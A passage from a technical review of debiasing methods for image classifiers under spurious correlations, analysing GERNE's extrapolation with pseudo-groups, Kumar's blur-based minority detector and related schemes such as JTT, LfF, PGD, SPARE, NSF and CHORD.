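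Precision and recall measure how good the sorting is. Precision is the fraction of the pseudo-minority that belongs to the minority, and recall is the fraction of the minority that is placed in the pseudo-minority. Computing either one requires group labels, so they are useful for studying the method on benchmarks but not for tuning it on new data.

### Proposition 1

Suppose that a fraction $p_1$ of the pseudo-minority and a smaller fraction $p_2$ of the pseudo-majority are true minority images. In a batch that takes a share $w$ of a class from the pseudo-minority, the expected minority share is

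$$w\,p_1 + (1-w)\,p_2.$$

Varying $w$ from 0 to 1 gives every share of minority images between $p_2$ and $p_1$, but none outside that range. If only a third of the pseudo-minority consists of minority images, no way of sampling from the two pseudo-groups will give a batch of half minority images.

In GERNE, $w$ is a coefficient in a combination of two losses, and it rises above 1 when $\beta$ is large enough. Proposition 1 of the paper states that GERNE can therefore simulate batches with attribute shares outside the range that sampling can reach. The proof solves for the $\beta$ that gives a desired minority share $p$. With two pseudo-groups, the solution simplifies to

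$$\beta = \frac{p - m}{c\,\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - t\right)(p_1 - p_2)} - 1,$$

where $m$ is the minority's share of the whole class. The solution exists unless $t$ is exactly one half or the two pseudo-groups have the same composition. Asaad and colleagues consider equal composition unlikely, since they train the biased model to treat the two kinds of image differently. On the strength of this proof, they also let $\beta$ exceed the upper limit that they derived for known groups.

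The formula shows that a suitable $\beta$ exists for each class, but it can't be used to set $\beta$ in practice, because $p_1$ and $p_2$ are unknown without group labels. The value has to be found by hyperparameter search instead, and the same $\beta$ may not suit every class.

### A blur test that flags minority images

Seeing what Proposition 1 involves requires pseudo-groups whose composition is known. Kumar published the composition of pseudo-groups for Waterbirds in August 2026, but sorted the images differently.

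Kumar's detector starts from a network trained to convergence, when its loss is close to zero on nearly all training images and no longer separates majority from minority. The detector blurs each image with a Gaussian kernel 21 pixels wide, about a tenth of the image's width, which destroys fine detail but leaves the coarse layout and colours. If the network's predicted class changes, the detector flags the image. This takes two passes through the network per image, one for the original and one for the blurred version, and requires no threshold tuning. The reasoning is that the network classifies majority images by a rule they all share, such as the background, but has to memorize minority images one by one, so blurring should change its predictions on minority images more easily.

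Kumar then retrained the network from its initial weights, sampling flagged and unflagged images of both classes equally often. The table gives the flag rates on the training set and the test accuracies after ordinary training, retraining on the pseudo-groups and retraining on the true groups.

| Group | Training images | Flagged | ERM | Pseudo-groups | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 7.3% | 99.7 | 97.8 | 96.8 |
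| Landbirds on water | 184 | 70.7% | 77.8 | 81.0 | 89.7 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 69.6% | 57.3 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 3.5% | 93.6 | 93.5 | 91.9 |

Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, a gain 82% as large as the one from true group labels. These results come from one dataset and one random seed. Kumar did not vary the blur width or compare the detector with published alternatives under the same conditions, so how well the detector works elsewhere is an open question.

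The detector flagged 462 images, of which 169 belong to the minority group, so its precision is only 36.6%. Its recall is 70.4%. Kumar regards the low precision as benign because giving extra weight to a majority image does less harm than giving too little to a minority image.

This is right about the harm to any single image, but the false positives also limit how much weight the minority as a whole can get. The detector flags 130 landbirds on water and 256 on land, so 34% of the flagged landbirds are minority images, compared with 1.6% of the unflagged ones. Sampling the two pools equally gives a minority share of about 18%. If the detector had flagged only the same 130 minority images, the share would have been 51%. Perfect recall at the existing precision would still have given only 17%. Minority images make up a larger share of the flagged waterbirds, 39 out of 76, and equal sampling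 gives 26%.

The accuracies are consistent with this. Retraining on pseudo-groups raised the share of the total weight on waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 13%, and their accuracy rose by 23.5 points, compared with the 28.5 that true labels would have added. The share on landbirds on water rose from 3.8% to 9%, and their accuracy rose by 3.2 points, compared with 11.9 for true labels. These results come from a single run, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

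### An illustration: extrapolating from the flagged pools

Suppose someone applied GERNE to Kumar's pools and wanted half of the landbirds' weight to fall on the minority. Nobody has reported this experiment, so the following calculation combines Kumar's flag rates with GERNE's formula.

Solving $0.337\,w + 0.016\,(1-w) = 0.5$ gives $w = 1.51$, so the weight must be about 1.5 for the flagged landbirds and about −0.5 for the unflagged ones. With $c = 0.5$, this requires $\beta \approx 6.1$, far above the ordinary limit of 3.3 for these pools. Each update is then 7.1 times one noisy gradient minus 6.1 times another.

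The same $\beta$ overshoots for waterbirds, whose flagged pool is purer, and would give their minority 81% of the class's weight instead of 50%. A separate $\beta$ for each class would solve this, but GERNE has only one.

Kumar's counts also show which landbirds would carry the weight:

| Landbirds | Images | Share of the class's weight | Weight per image (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| On water, flagged | 130 | 50.8% | 14.4 |
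| On water, not flagged | 54 | −0.8% | −0.57 |
| On land, flagged | 256 | 100.1% | 14.4 |
| On land, not flagged | 3,242 | −50.1% | −0.57 |

As Proposition 1 guarantees, each background receives 50% of the weight in total. But the 50% for landbirds on land consists of 100% on the 256 flagged images and −50% on the other 3,242. Nine out of ten landbirds have a negative weight, so the training objective improves if the model gets them wrong. They include 54 landbirds on water, which belong to the group that the method is supposed to help.

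At a more moderate setting of $\beta = 3.3$, no weight is negative, and the minority shares are about 32% for landbirds and 51% for waterbirds, well above what equal sampling gives. But almost all the weight is then on 462 of the 4,795 training images.

### Flagged majority images are not typical

The negative weights would be harmless if the flagged landbirds on land were typical of their group. Flagged and unflagged images in the group would then have the same average loss $L$ throughout training, and $1.001L - 0.501L$ would equal $0.5L$, as if one had drawn fewer images from the group. Proposition 1 depends on this unstated assumption. Its proof accounts for how common each attribute value is, but not for which images have it. When the groups are known, the assumption holds because the algorithm draws images at random within each group.

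It generally fails with pseudo-groups, because the sorting is designed to select unusual images. A majority image enters GERNE's pseudo-minority only if the biased model has little confidence in its label. In Kumar's experiment, such an image is one of the 7.3% of landbirds on land whose classification changes when they are blurred. According to Kumar, the network has memorized these images instead of classifying them by the shared rule. Han and Zou (2024), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation Requires Preciser Group Inference*, observed something similar with another way of inferring groups, where the images put in the wrong group tended to resemble the images they were placed with.

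Flagged majority images can also be unusual because their class labels are wrong. If somebody labels a picture of a duck on a lake "landbird", a biased model gives that label little probability. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* that when labels are noisy, the images a biased classifier gets wrong are mostly mislabelled majority images, not correctly labelled minority ones. They add that keeping only the images with the highest loss makes this worse, and GERNE's ranking does that. On Waterbirds, a label error rate of 5% would produce about 240 mislabelled images, as many as there are minority images. GERNE would give such an image a large positive weight and so train the model on the wrong label.

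Once the premise fails, the positive and negative terms no longer cancel. The model can lower its total loss by fitting the 386 flagged landbirds individually while getting steadily worse on the 3,296 others. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so nothing in the objective stops this. A simple classifier that judges by the bird's shape can hardly do well on some landbirds on land and badly on the rest, because whatever helps with some helps with the others, but a large network can memorize which ones are flagged.

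### Negative weights in related methods

Problems of this sort are familiar from other parts of machine learning. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Overfitting in Supervised Classification from Two Unlabeled Datasets*, considered how to train a classifier when no example has a label, but there are two pools of examples with known and different proportions of the two classes. If 60% of one pool and 40% of the other are positive, the average loss on positive examples is three times the first pool's loss minus twice the second's:

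$$3\,(0.6P + 0.4N) - 2\,(0.4P + 0.6N) = P,$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the average losses on positive and negative examples when one treats them all as positive. This is the same algebra as in Proposition 1. Lu and colleagues state the premise openly, namely that the examples of a class have the same distribution in both pools.

They found severe overfitting even when this premise held. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the test error began to rise at about the time the estimated training loss fell below zero, which is impossible for a real average of non-negative losses. The overfitting was worse in deep networks than in a linear model, and neither weight decay nor dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) prevented it. With a finite training set, a flexible model can exploit accidental differences between the pools, and in GERNE's case it has more to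 exploit because the differences are systematic.

*Mitigating Overfitting* proposes estimating each class's loss separately and either replacing negative estimates with zero or penalizing them. This improved accuracy considerably. Lu and colleagues could compute these separate estimates because they assumed that the composition of each pool was known. An exact counterpart for GERNE would need $p_1$ and $p_2$, which are unavailable for the same reason as the group labels.

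*Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead* (2020) describes similar failures in several other settings, including learning from only positive and unlabelled examples. The method in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) is more closely related to GERNE and extrapolates from the losses on different training environments. The paper calls the resulting mixtures "quasidistributions" because they can assign negative probabilities to some examples. It also notes that the extrapolated loss may not be convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys) even if all the original losses are.

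None of this shows that GERNE fails with unlabelled groups. Asaad and colleagues choose $\beta$ by validation score, which will reject settings at which training visibly breaks down. But the proposition guarantees only the right proportions, and these determine the loss only if the images within each group are interchangeable.

### The threshold experiment

Asaad and colleagues tested the effect of $t$ using the version of ten-class Colored MNIST with 249 minority images among 55,000. They trained one biased model, formed pseudo-groups at five thresholds and, for each threshold, chose the $\beta$ that gave the best accuracy on the unbiased test set.

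The number of images that each threshold selects explains much of the reported precision and recall. The last two columns of this table give the best precision and recall that a perfect ranking could achieve, ignoring small differences between the digits.

| $t$ | Images in the pseudo-minority | Highest possible recall | Highest possible precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | about 28 | 11% | 100% |
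| 0.001 | 55 | 22% | 100% |
| 0.003 | 165 | 66% | 100% |
| 0.005 | 275 | 100% | 91% |
| 0.01 | 550 | 100% | 45% |

At $t = 0.0005$ the precision was 1, so every selected image was a true minority image. It stayed close to 1 up to $t = 0.003$, so the ranking was nearly perfect for the 165 or so images on which the biased model was least confident. At $t = 0.01$ the precision was below 40%, but by then the pseudo-minority was more than twice the size of the real minority, so even a perfect ranking would have given a precision below 50%. Colour is easy for a network to learn, however, and the sorting is likely to be less clean on photographs.

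At the smallest threshold, with only about 28 identified minority images, fewer than three per digit, GERNE reached about 70% accuracy on the test set, compared with 35% for ERM and 77% for fully tuned GERNE without group labels. A few minority images identified with certainty can evidently improve accuracy a lot, at least on simple images like these. The 70% figure is slightly optimistic because Asaad and colleagues tuned $\beta$ on the test set.

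The best $\beta$ fell as $t$ rose from 0.0005 to 0.003 and was higher again at 0.01. Asaad and colleagues attribute the fall to the pseudo-minority containing more, and more varied, minority images, which reduces the need to rely heavily on each one. They attribute the later rise to majority images entering the pseudo-minority, which a larger $\beta$ has to compensate for.

The explanation of the fall is plausible, and the mixture formula supports it indirectly. As long as precision is close to 1, the $\beta$ needed for a given minority share barely changes with $t$. True balance among ten colours requires giving the minority 90% of each class's weight. At $c = 0.5$, this takes a $\beta$ of about 2.6 at both $t = 0.0005$ and $t = 0.003$. Something other than the proportions must therefore cause the fall, and variety is the obvious candidate.

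The rise is harder to interpret as a success for extrapolation. All the best values of $\beta$ lay between roughly 2.2 and 2.8. Asaad and colleagues do not give $c$ for this experiment, but it was probably 0.5, as in their runs with known groups on the same dataset. With $c = 1$, the pseudo-majority would have had a weight of about −60% or lower at $t = 0.0005$, where nearly all of its examples belong to the true majority. Training would then probably have diverged, as it did with known groups as soon as the majority's weight became negative.

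If $c$ was 0.5, the ordinary limit on $\beta$ was about 3.0 at every threshold, and none of the best settings exceeded it. At $t = 0.01$, restoring a 90% minority share from a pool that is 40% minority would have taken a $\beta$ of about 8. The tuned $\beta$ was far smaller and gave a minority share below 40%. On this reading, the experiment shows that GERNE tolerates imperfect pseudo-groups quite well, but with $\beta$ still in the range that ordinary sampling can reach.

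### Sorting the images more accurately

Asaad and colleagues conclude from the experiment that high precision and high recall are both crucial. Han and Zou reach the same view after observing that the same methods do much worse with inferred groups than with true ones. They argue that researchers have worked too much on the training step and too little on inferring the groups.

Their own method, called GIC (group inference via data comparison), does not use a biased model's confidence in the true label. It trains a small classifier to predict the spurious attribute itself, on features taken from an existing network. Since there are no attribute labels to learn from, it looks for a prediction $\hat{a}$ with two properties. In the training data $\hat{a}$ should be closely related to the class $y$, and this relation should be different in a second dataset, the comparison data. GIC maximizes

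$$I(y;\hat{a}) + \gamma\, \mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{train}}(y \mid \hat{a})\,\|\,P_{\text{comp}}(y \mid \hat{a})\big),$$

where the mutual information $I$ measures how much $\hat{a}$ reveals about $y$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far apart two distributions are, and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms.

Waterbirds illustrates why this can separate the background from the bird. In the training set, 98% of the images with a land background show landbirds, but in the balanced validation set, a land background doesn't help predict the bird. A classifier that uses the background therefore scores well on both terms. A classifier that uses the bird's shape scores well on the first term but gets zero on the second, because shape is equally informative in both datasets.

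Han and Zou report higher precision and recall than earlier inference methods, and worst-group accuracies that nearly match those obtained with true group labels. The comparison data need no group labels, and one version of the method doesn't need their class labels either. But their mix of groups must differ from that of the training data. If both sets come from a random split of one image collection, their mixes will differ only by chance, and there will be no real difference for the second term to detect. Han and Zou suggest using unlabelled images from the test distribution or resampling the training set unevenly.

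## Other ways to find and correct for minority examples

GERNE with pseudo-groups is one of many two-stage schemes, which first identify likely minority examples and then train with more weight on them. The schemes differ in how they identify these examples and how they correct for them. These choices are largely independent. One could run GERNE's update on the groups that GIC infers, or apply any of the corrections below to the images that Kumar's blur test flags. One therefore can't tell from a high final score alone whether it is due to the identification or the correction. Before 2025, most schemes identified minority examples from a network's errors, confidence or gradients. Several from 2025 and 2026 use its internal features instead.

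### Giving more weight to errors

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed one of the simplest schemes, known as JTT. It trains an ordinary ERM model for a limited number of steps and puts all the training examples that this model misclassifies in an error set $E$. A new model then minimizes

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i),$$

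where the upweighting factor $\lambda$ is a hyperparameter. In practice, each pass through the data includes the examples in $E$ $\lambda$ times and all the others once. The ERM model has to stop early, because a network that has fitted every training example makes no errors and leaves $E$ empty.

On Waterbirds, a perfect error set would be exactly the 240 minority images, and $\lambda = 19$ would give them as much total weight as the 4,555 majority images. JTT has no counterpart to GERNE's threshold $t$. The number of errors determines the size of the set, and all errors get the same weight, however confident the wrong prediction was.

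On Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments, JTT raised worst-group accuracy over ERM by an average of 16.2 points but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. This gain closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and Group DRO. JTT used no group labels in training, but Liu and colleagues chose its settings by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. In their comparison, JTT, which keeps its error set fixed, also did substantially better than CVaR DRO, which reselects the highest-loss examples at every step.

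### Training a biased and a debiased network together

A year earlier, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, had proposed training two networks side by side, one deliberately biased and one debiased. Their method (LfF) trains the biased network with the generalized cross-entropy loss,

$$\mathrm{GCE}(p) = \frac{1 - p^q}{q}, \qquad \nabla\,\mathrm{GCE} = p^q\, \nabla\,\mathrm{CE},$$

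where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class and CE is ordinary cross-entropy. The hyperparameter $q$ lies between 0 and 1, and a common choice is 0.7. As $q$ approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy.

The factor $p^q$ shrinks the gradients of images that the network gets wrong. With ordinary cross-entropy, the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct class's score has size $1 - p$, so the gradient for an image with $p = 0.01$ is about ten times as large as for one with $p = 0.9$. With $q = 0.7$, the sizes become 0.039 and 0.093, so the badly classified image has less than half the gradient of the well-classified one. The network therefore keeps learning mostly from images that fit its current rule, and the exceptions have little effect. GERNE's strong weight decay and low learning rate for the biased model serve the same purpose.

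At every step, the debiased network trains on the same batch with ordinary cross-entropy, but each image has the weight

$$W = \frac{\mathrm{CE}_B}{\mathrm{CE}_B + \mathrm{CE}_D},$$

where $\mathrm{CE}_B$ and $\mathrm{CE}_D$ are the image's losses under the biased and debiased networks. Suppose that the biased network gives a majority image a probability of 0.99 and the debiased one gives it 0.60. The weight is then about 0.02. For a minority image with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.30, it is 0.79. LfF never divides the images into two groups, so it needs no threshold.

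With 0.5% minority examples, LfF raised accuracy on the unbiased test set from 35.3% to 63.4% on ten-class Colored MNIST and from 17.9% to 31.7% on Corrupted CIFAR-10. Liu and colleagues object that interleaving the updates of two networks generally destabilizes training. JTT avoids this by identifying the minority examples only once.

### Sampling by the size of the gradient

Ahn, Kim and Yun (2022), in *Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-Sample Gradient*, kept the biased network and its loss from LfF but changed the signal. Their method, PGD, computes the cross-entropy gradient of each training image under the finished biased network. It then draws images for the final training with probabilities proportional to the lengths (norms) of these gradients:

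$$h_i = \frac{\lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CE}(x_i, y_i) \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CE}(x_j, y_j) \rVert}.$$

To save computation, PGD uses only the gradient with respect to the last layer's parameters. With two classes, and leaving aside the layer's constant terms, the norm of this gradient is $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,\lVert z \rVert$, where $p$ is the probability the biased network gives to the true class and $z$ is the feature vector that enters the last layer. GERNE ranks images by $1-p$, the network's lack of confidence in the true class, while PGD's signal multiplies this quantity by the length of the feature vector.

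The mixture of sampled images depends on how confident the biased network is. Suppose that all feature vectors have the same length and that the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.05 on the minority images of Waterbirds. The minority then makes up half of the sampled images if that probability is 0.95 on the majority images, and 83% if it is 0.99. PGD has an optional exponent on the gradient norm that could adjust this share. Ahn and colleagues set it to 1 by default.

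PGD did better than LfF and JTT on every image benchmark where Ahn and colleagues compare the three methods. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples, PGD reached 42.0% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for LfF, 33.6% for JTT and 25.9% for ordinary training. The largest gain was on a harder variant of Colored MNIST, in which seven attributes besides the digit are each correlated with the class. With a 20% minority for each attribute, PGD reached 89.1% and JTT 68.0%.

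The Colored MNIST results are harder to interpret. With 0.5% minority examples, PGD reached 96.9%, but ordinary training reached 60.9%, far above the 35.3% that Nam and colleagues found. Ahn and colleagues used data augmentation that included random colour changes. Since colour is the spurious feature, the augmentation may itself have removed part of the bias.

### Matching the two groups' gradient contributions

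JTT, PGD and ordinary reweighting all fix the weights before the final training starts. In *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that when they used reweighting on Colored MNIST, accuracy on unbiased data rose steeply at first and then gradually declined, whichever fixed ratio they used. The loss on the few minority images soon fell almost to zero, so their weighted gradients became small and the majority images dominated training again.

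Gradient alignment recomputes the ratio at every step. It measures an image's contribution by $1 - p$, which is proportional to the size of the gradient on the network's output scores, and multiplies the loss of all majority images in the batch by

$$r = \frac{\sum_{\text{minority}} (1 - p_i)}{\gamma \sum_{\text{majority}} (1 - p_i)}.$$

With $\gamma = 1$, the two groups' total contributions are then equal.

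Suppose a batch has 95 majority and 5 minority images. While the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 for every image, $r$ is 5/95 = 0.053, the same as under ordinary reweighting. Later the probability may rise to 0.98 for the memorized minority images and 0.90 for the majority images. Ordinary reweighting still multiplies the majority loss by 0.053, so the majority contributes five times as much as the minority. Gradient alignment lowers the factor to 0.011, which makes the contributions equal again. With gradient alignment, accuracy in the Colored MNIST experiment stayed high instead of declining. GERNE's expected group weights are fixed throughout training, so they do not adjust to such a shift.

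Zhao and colleagues also changed how to find the minority. They train two biased networks and compare their confidence in each image's true class. If both are confident, both train on the image as usual, and if neither is, neither trains on it. If only one is confident, it has probably memorized an exception, and a reversed gradient step makes it forget the image. An image's score is one minus the two networks' average confidence, averaged over all of training, which avoids having to choose the best time to stop. Images that score above a threshold form the pseudo-minority. *Delving into Identify-Emphasize Paradigm for Combating Unknown Bias* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) later added training tasks that require no class labels, to encourage the network to learn a wider range of features.

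### Size, ratio and direction

Despite its name, gradient alignment compares only the sizes of the groups' gradient contributions, not their directions. Two groups' contributions can be equal even when their gradients point in opposite directions. The next table compares the method with the other schemes that use gradients.

| Scheme | What it takes from the gradients | What it does in the final training |
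|---|---|---|
| LfF | A factor $p^q$ on each image's gradient, in the biased network only | Weights each image by its relative loss, updated at every step |
| PGD | The size of each image's gradient | Samples images with fixed probabilities |
| Gradient alignment | The ratio of the groups' total gradient sizes | Rescales the majority's loss at every step |
| GERNE | The difference between two batch gradients, including its direction | Steps further along this difference |

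LfF, PGD and gradient alignment never give an image a negative weight in the final training, so sampling the same images in suitable proportions would produce the same updates on average. GERNE can give images negative weights, and does so for pseudo-groups if $\beta$ is large enough. At smaller $\beta$, it differs from fixed reweighting only in its noise, even though it constructs each step from a direction.

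Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use direction quite differently. They leave the network's parameters unchanged and look at how a gradient step would change its internal activations for one image. Their method first decomposes the activations of image patches into about ten recurring patterns per class, called concepts. It then identifies which concepts a corrective step adds when the network has missed a waterbird, and which it removes when the network has mistaken a landbird for one. If the step adds "sea" in the first case and removes it in the second, the network is probably using the sea as evidence for waterbirds. A concept's score is the average of how often the step adds it for missed members of the class and how often the step removes it for false alarms.

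Suppressing the top-scoring concepts at prediction time, without retraining, raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points on Waterbirds and 10.4 on CelebA. The method needs class labels for a held-out set but no group labels. Its concepts match the background in Waterbirds well. On CelebA they are only weakly related to gender, so the higher accuracy there doesn't show that the method found the annotated attribute.

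### Clustering early outputs

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, look at the network's outputs after one or two passes through the data. They prove for a simplified network that the majority and minority examples should be separable by then if the spurious feature is strong enough. Their method, SPARE, clusters the outputs within each class and chooses the number of clusters using the silhouette score, a standard measure of cluster separation. It then samples each image with probability proportional to $1/n^{\lambda}$, where $n$ is the size of the image's cluster.

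A whole cluster therefore receives a weight proportional to $n^{1-\lambda}$. Sampling is ordinary at $\lambda = 0$, all clusters have equal weight at $\lambda = 1$, and smaller clusters have more weight than larger ones above 1. $\lambda$ has much the same role as $c(\beta+1)$ in GERNE, except that no weight can become negative. If SPARE separated the landbirds of Waterbirds perfectly by background, $\lambda = 2$ would give the landbirds on water 95% of the class's weight. SPARE sets $\lambda$ from the silhouette score instead of tuning it.

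One of its experiments on Waterbirds separates the effect of the groups from that of the correction. JTT had a worst-group accuracy of 83.1% with its own error set and 86.2% when it upweighted using SPARE's clusters instead. On the same clusters, group DRO reached 87.6% and SPARE's own sampling reached 91.6%. Replacing JTT's upweighting with SPARE's sampling therefore added 5.4 points, while changing the groups added only 3.1, which is less than the variation of about 3.5 points between JTT's runs. This counts against Han and Zou's view that the training step has received too much attention, though the result comes from a single dataset.

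Better sorting seems to matter more on UrbanCars, where both the background and a nearby object are correlated with whether a car is urban or rural. SPARE's worst-group accuracy there was 76.9%, compared with 55.8% for JTT and 75.2% for Group DRO with true group labels. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues explain that JTT puts many minority examples in the majority group and then has to give its small error set a very large weight. If that set has a correlation of its own, the large weight strengthens that correlation. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST, SPARE reached 83.0%, JTT 74.5% and LfF 0.0%, which was no better than ERM. LfF's gains on the ten-class version evidently don't carry over to every set-up.

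SPARE times its clustering by how many minority examples the clusters recover on a labelled validation set. A subset of ImageNet had no such labels, so Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues looked at clusters from several early passes instead. They noticed that the network was using green leaves to recognise insects, so it misclassified many frogs. Sampling by cluster raised accuracy on the minority frog images from 80.8% to 92.3%.

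### Distances between features

DFR retrains only a network's last layer. This can work because the earlier layers of a biased network often still encode the shape of the bird, even if the last layer relies on the background. Retraining changes only a small linear classifier, which takes seconds once the features are stored. DFR needs group labels to balance the retraining data, but several later methods are designed to work without them. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), from 2023, uses the first model's confidence to choose which examples to emphasize when retraining the last layer.

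Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, use the positions of the examples in feature space. Their method, NSF, computes the average feature vector, or centroid, $\mu_k$ of each class $k$. It then compares an example's distance from its own centroid with its distance from the nearest other one:

$$d(z, y) = \lVert z - \mu_y \rVert^2 - \min_{u \neq y} \lVert z - \mu_u \rVert^2.$$

Examples with positive $d$ lie closer to another class than to their own and form the pseudo-minority. A nearest-centroid classifier would misclassify exactly these examples, so the pseudo-minority is a kind of error set, as in JTT, but from a much simpler classifier.

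Li and colleagues show when this works in a model with two classes, $y = \pm 1$, and features $(Ba, y)$ plus noise. The spurious attribute $a$ equals $y$ for a fraction $\rho$ of the examples, and $B$ sets the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core feature. The centroid of class $y$ is then $((2\rho - 1)By,\; y)$, and for a minority example, with $a = -y$,

$$d = 4\left(B^2(2\rho - 1) - 1\right).$$

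This is positive only if $B^2(2\rho - 1) > 1$. With a 95% majority, $B$ must exceed about 1.05, but with a 60% majority it must exceed 2.24. Below this limit, every minority example stays closer to its own centroid, so the method finds nothing to correct. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NSF may not suit weaker biases.

To correct for the bias, NSF first estimates where each class's centroid would be without it, by averaging the mean feature vectors of the pseudo-minority and pseudo-majority with equal weight. It then learns one scaling of the feature channels, shared by all classes, that moves examples towards their class's corrected centroid. This shrinks channels that differ between the two pseudo-groups. Finally, it trains a new last layer on equal numbers from each pseudo-group, omitting pseudo-minority examples that remain closer to another class after the scaling. On Waterbirds,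 worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6% to 91.1%. Scaling alone gave 87.9% and balanced sampling alone gave 86.9%. With random groups instead of the inferred ones, worst-group accuracy was only 74.0%.

Waterbirds favors this method because NSF learns its scaling on the validation set, where the backgrounds are balanced within each class. If the centroids also come from that set, $2\rho - 1$ is zero and the theorem cannot explain the result. The poor result with random groups still suggests that the sorting contributes something. CelebA has no such balance, and NSF raised worst-group accuracy on it from 47.2% to 84.3%.

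### Agreement across several representations

Other attributes and noise can hide the spurious feature in one network's features but not in another's. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) therefore extends NSF to several sets of features, called views. For photographs, its method, CHORD, uses the features of the network it is correcting, a rescaled version of those features, and the features of six networks trained in other ways, including CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. In each view, CHORD splits every class by the distance rule above. A split is a list of images, so CHORD can transfer it between networks without matching their features.

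CHORD then tests each split in the feature space of the network it is correcting. It learns a scaling that reduces the difference between the two halves of the split, and keeps an image only if it was closer to the wrong class before the scaling and is closer to its own class afterwards. Li and colleagues call this change "reversal". Images that pass the test in several views tend to receive more weight when CHORD retrains the last layer.

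On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 84.3% with a single view and 89.1% with all views, about the same as Group DRO's 88.9% with true group labels. It was 86.8% when Li and colleagues gave equal weight to every image that passed in any view, instead of weighting by agreement.

The reversal test protects against some bad splits. With one added view from CLIP, replacing its split with a random one lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 77.1% without the test, but only to 83.4% with it. But when Li and colleagues replaced the splits of all six additional networks with random ones, accuracy fell to 75.3%, well below the single-view result. CHORD therefore depends on having other networks whose features separate the relevant attribute, and these may be scarce in specialized fields. It also uses the validation set, so its 93.1% on Waterbirds should be read with the same caution as NSF's result.

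Speech has no single natural choice of groups, so a separate test on it is useful. Li and colleagues trained one CHORD model to recognise emotions, then evaluated it with speakers grouped in five ways, by sex, by race, by sex and race combined, and by two different divisions of age. Worst-group accuracy was higher than ERM's under all five, and the average rose from 59.6% to 67.0%.

### Concepts from a diffusion model

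Errors and unusual features indicate which examples are exceptions without identifying the spurious attribute. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* describes D2CP, a method that tries to identify this attribute. It starts with a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. An attached encoder represents each training image as a set of concept tokens, which ideally correspond to separate properties such as background or gender.

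A linear classifier then learns to predict the class from these tokens. D2CP takes the images in each class about which this classifier is most confident, averages each token over them, and scores the token by how strongly its average pushes the classifier towards one class. It treats the tokens that score highest in both classes as spurious and uses their values to give every image a pseudo-label for the attribute. Unlike JTT and GERNE, which look for images on which a biased model does badly, D2CP learns from those on which it does well. The score doesn't distinguish a spurious concept from a core one, since both predict the class, so the procedure relies on the spurious one being dominant.

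In the correction step, one branch of the network predicts the class and another predicts the pseudo-attribute. Each branch removes from its features the directions that the other branch's classifier uses. For example, the class branch replaces its features $h$ with $(I - QQ^\top)h$, where the columns of $Q$ are an orthonormal basis for the directions used to predict the pseudo-attribute. Group DRO then trains both branches.

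The paper tests the pseudo-labels by training these two branches with random, mined and true attribute labels under the same settings. The table gives the worst-group accuracies.

| Dataset | Random labels | Mined labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 75.3 ± 4.3 | 83.3 ± 1.7 | 90.4 ± 0.5 |
| CelebA | 68.5 ± 1.1 | 88.7 ± 2.7 | 89.8 ± 1.4 |
| Colored MNIST, two classes | 0.0 | 88.4 ± 1.3 | 92.8 ± 2.1 |

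The mined labels give about 95% of the improvement that true labels give over random ones on CelebA and Colored MNIST, but only 53% on Waterbirds. The comparison holds the correction fixed, so the remaining seven-point gap on Waterbirds must come from errors in the labels. However, the labels need not be very accurate. On CelebA, they are right for only 50.3% of the training images in one group (blond men, by the usual numbering), yet worst-group accuracy is within about a point of what true labels give.

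The full method gave the best result on Waterbirds, 90.8%, by combining the mined labels and the two branches with pseudo-labels from XRM, an earlier method for inferring groups. Without the branches, the mined labels alone gave 85.6% and XRM's alone gave 86.3%. Adding the branches to the mined labels, without XRM's, lowered the result to 83.3%. The gain on Waterbirds therefore depends at least as much on XRM as on the diffusion model. D2CP also has an exponent that increases the sampling weight of small groups. It worked best at around 1.8 on Waterbirds and 1.2 on CelebA, above the default of 1, and accuracy fell when it was too large.

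### Generating new minority examples

All the corrections so far reuse the same few minority images, but in Lee and colleagues' experiment on Colored MNIST, a larger variety of minority images helped more than showing a small set more often. *SAGE* (Luo, Zhao and Liu, 2026) generates additional images instead.

SAGE clusters the images within each class by their CLIP features and adapts Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, to produce images like those in each cluster. Each prompt combines the class name with an invented word whose meaning the generator learns from the cluster. After merging clusters whose words mean nearly the same thing, SAGE generates as many new images as the training set contains, choosing each cluster with probability inversely proportional to its size.

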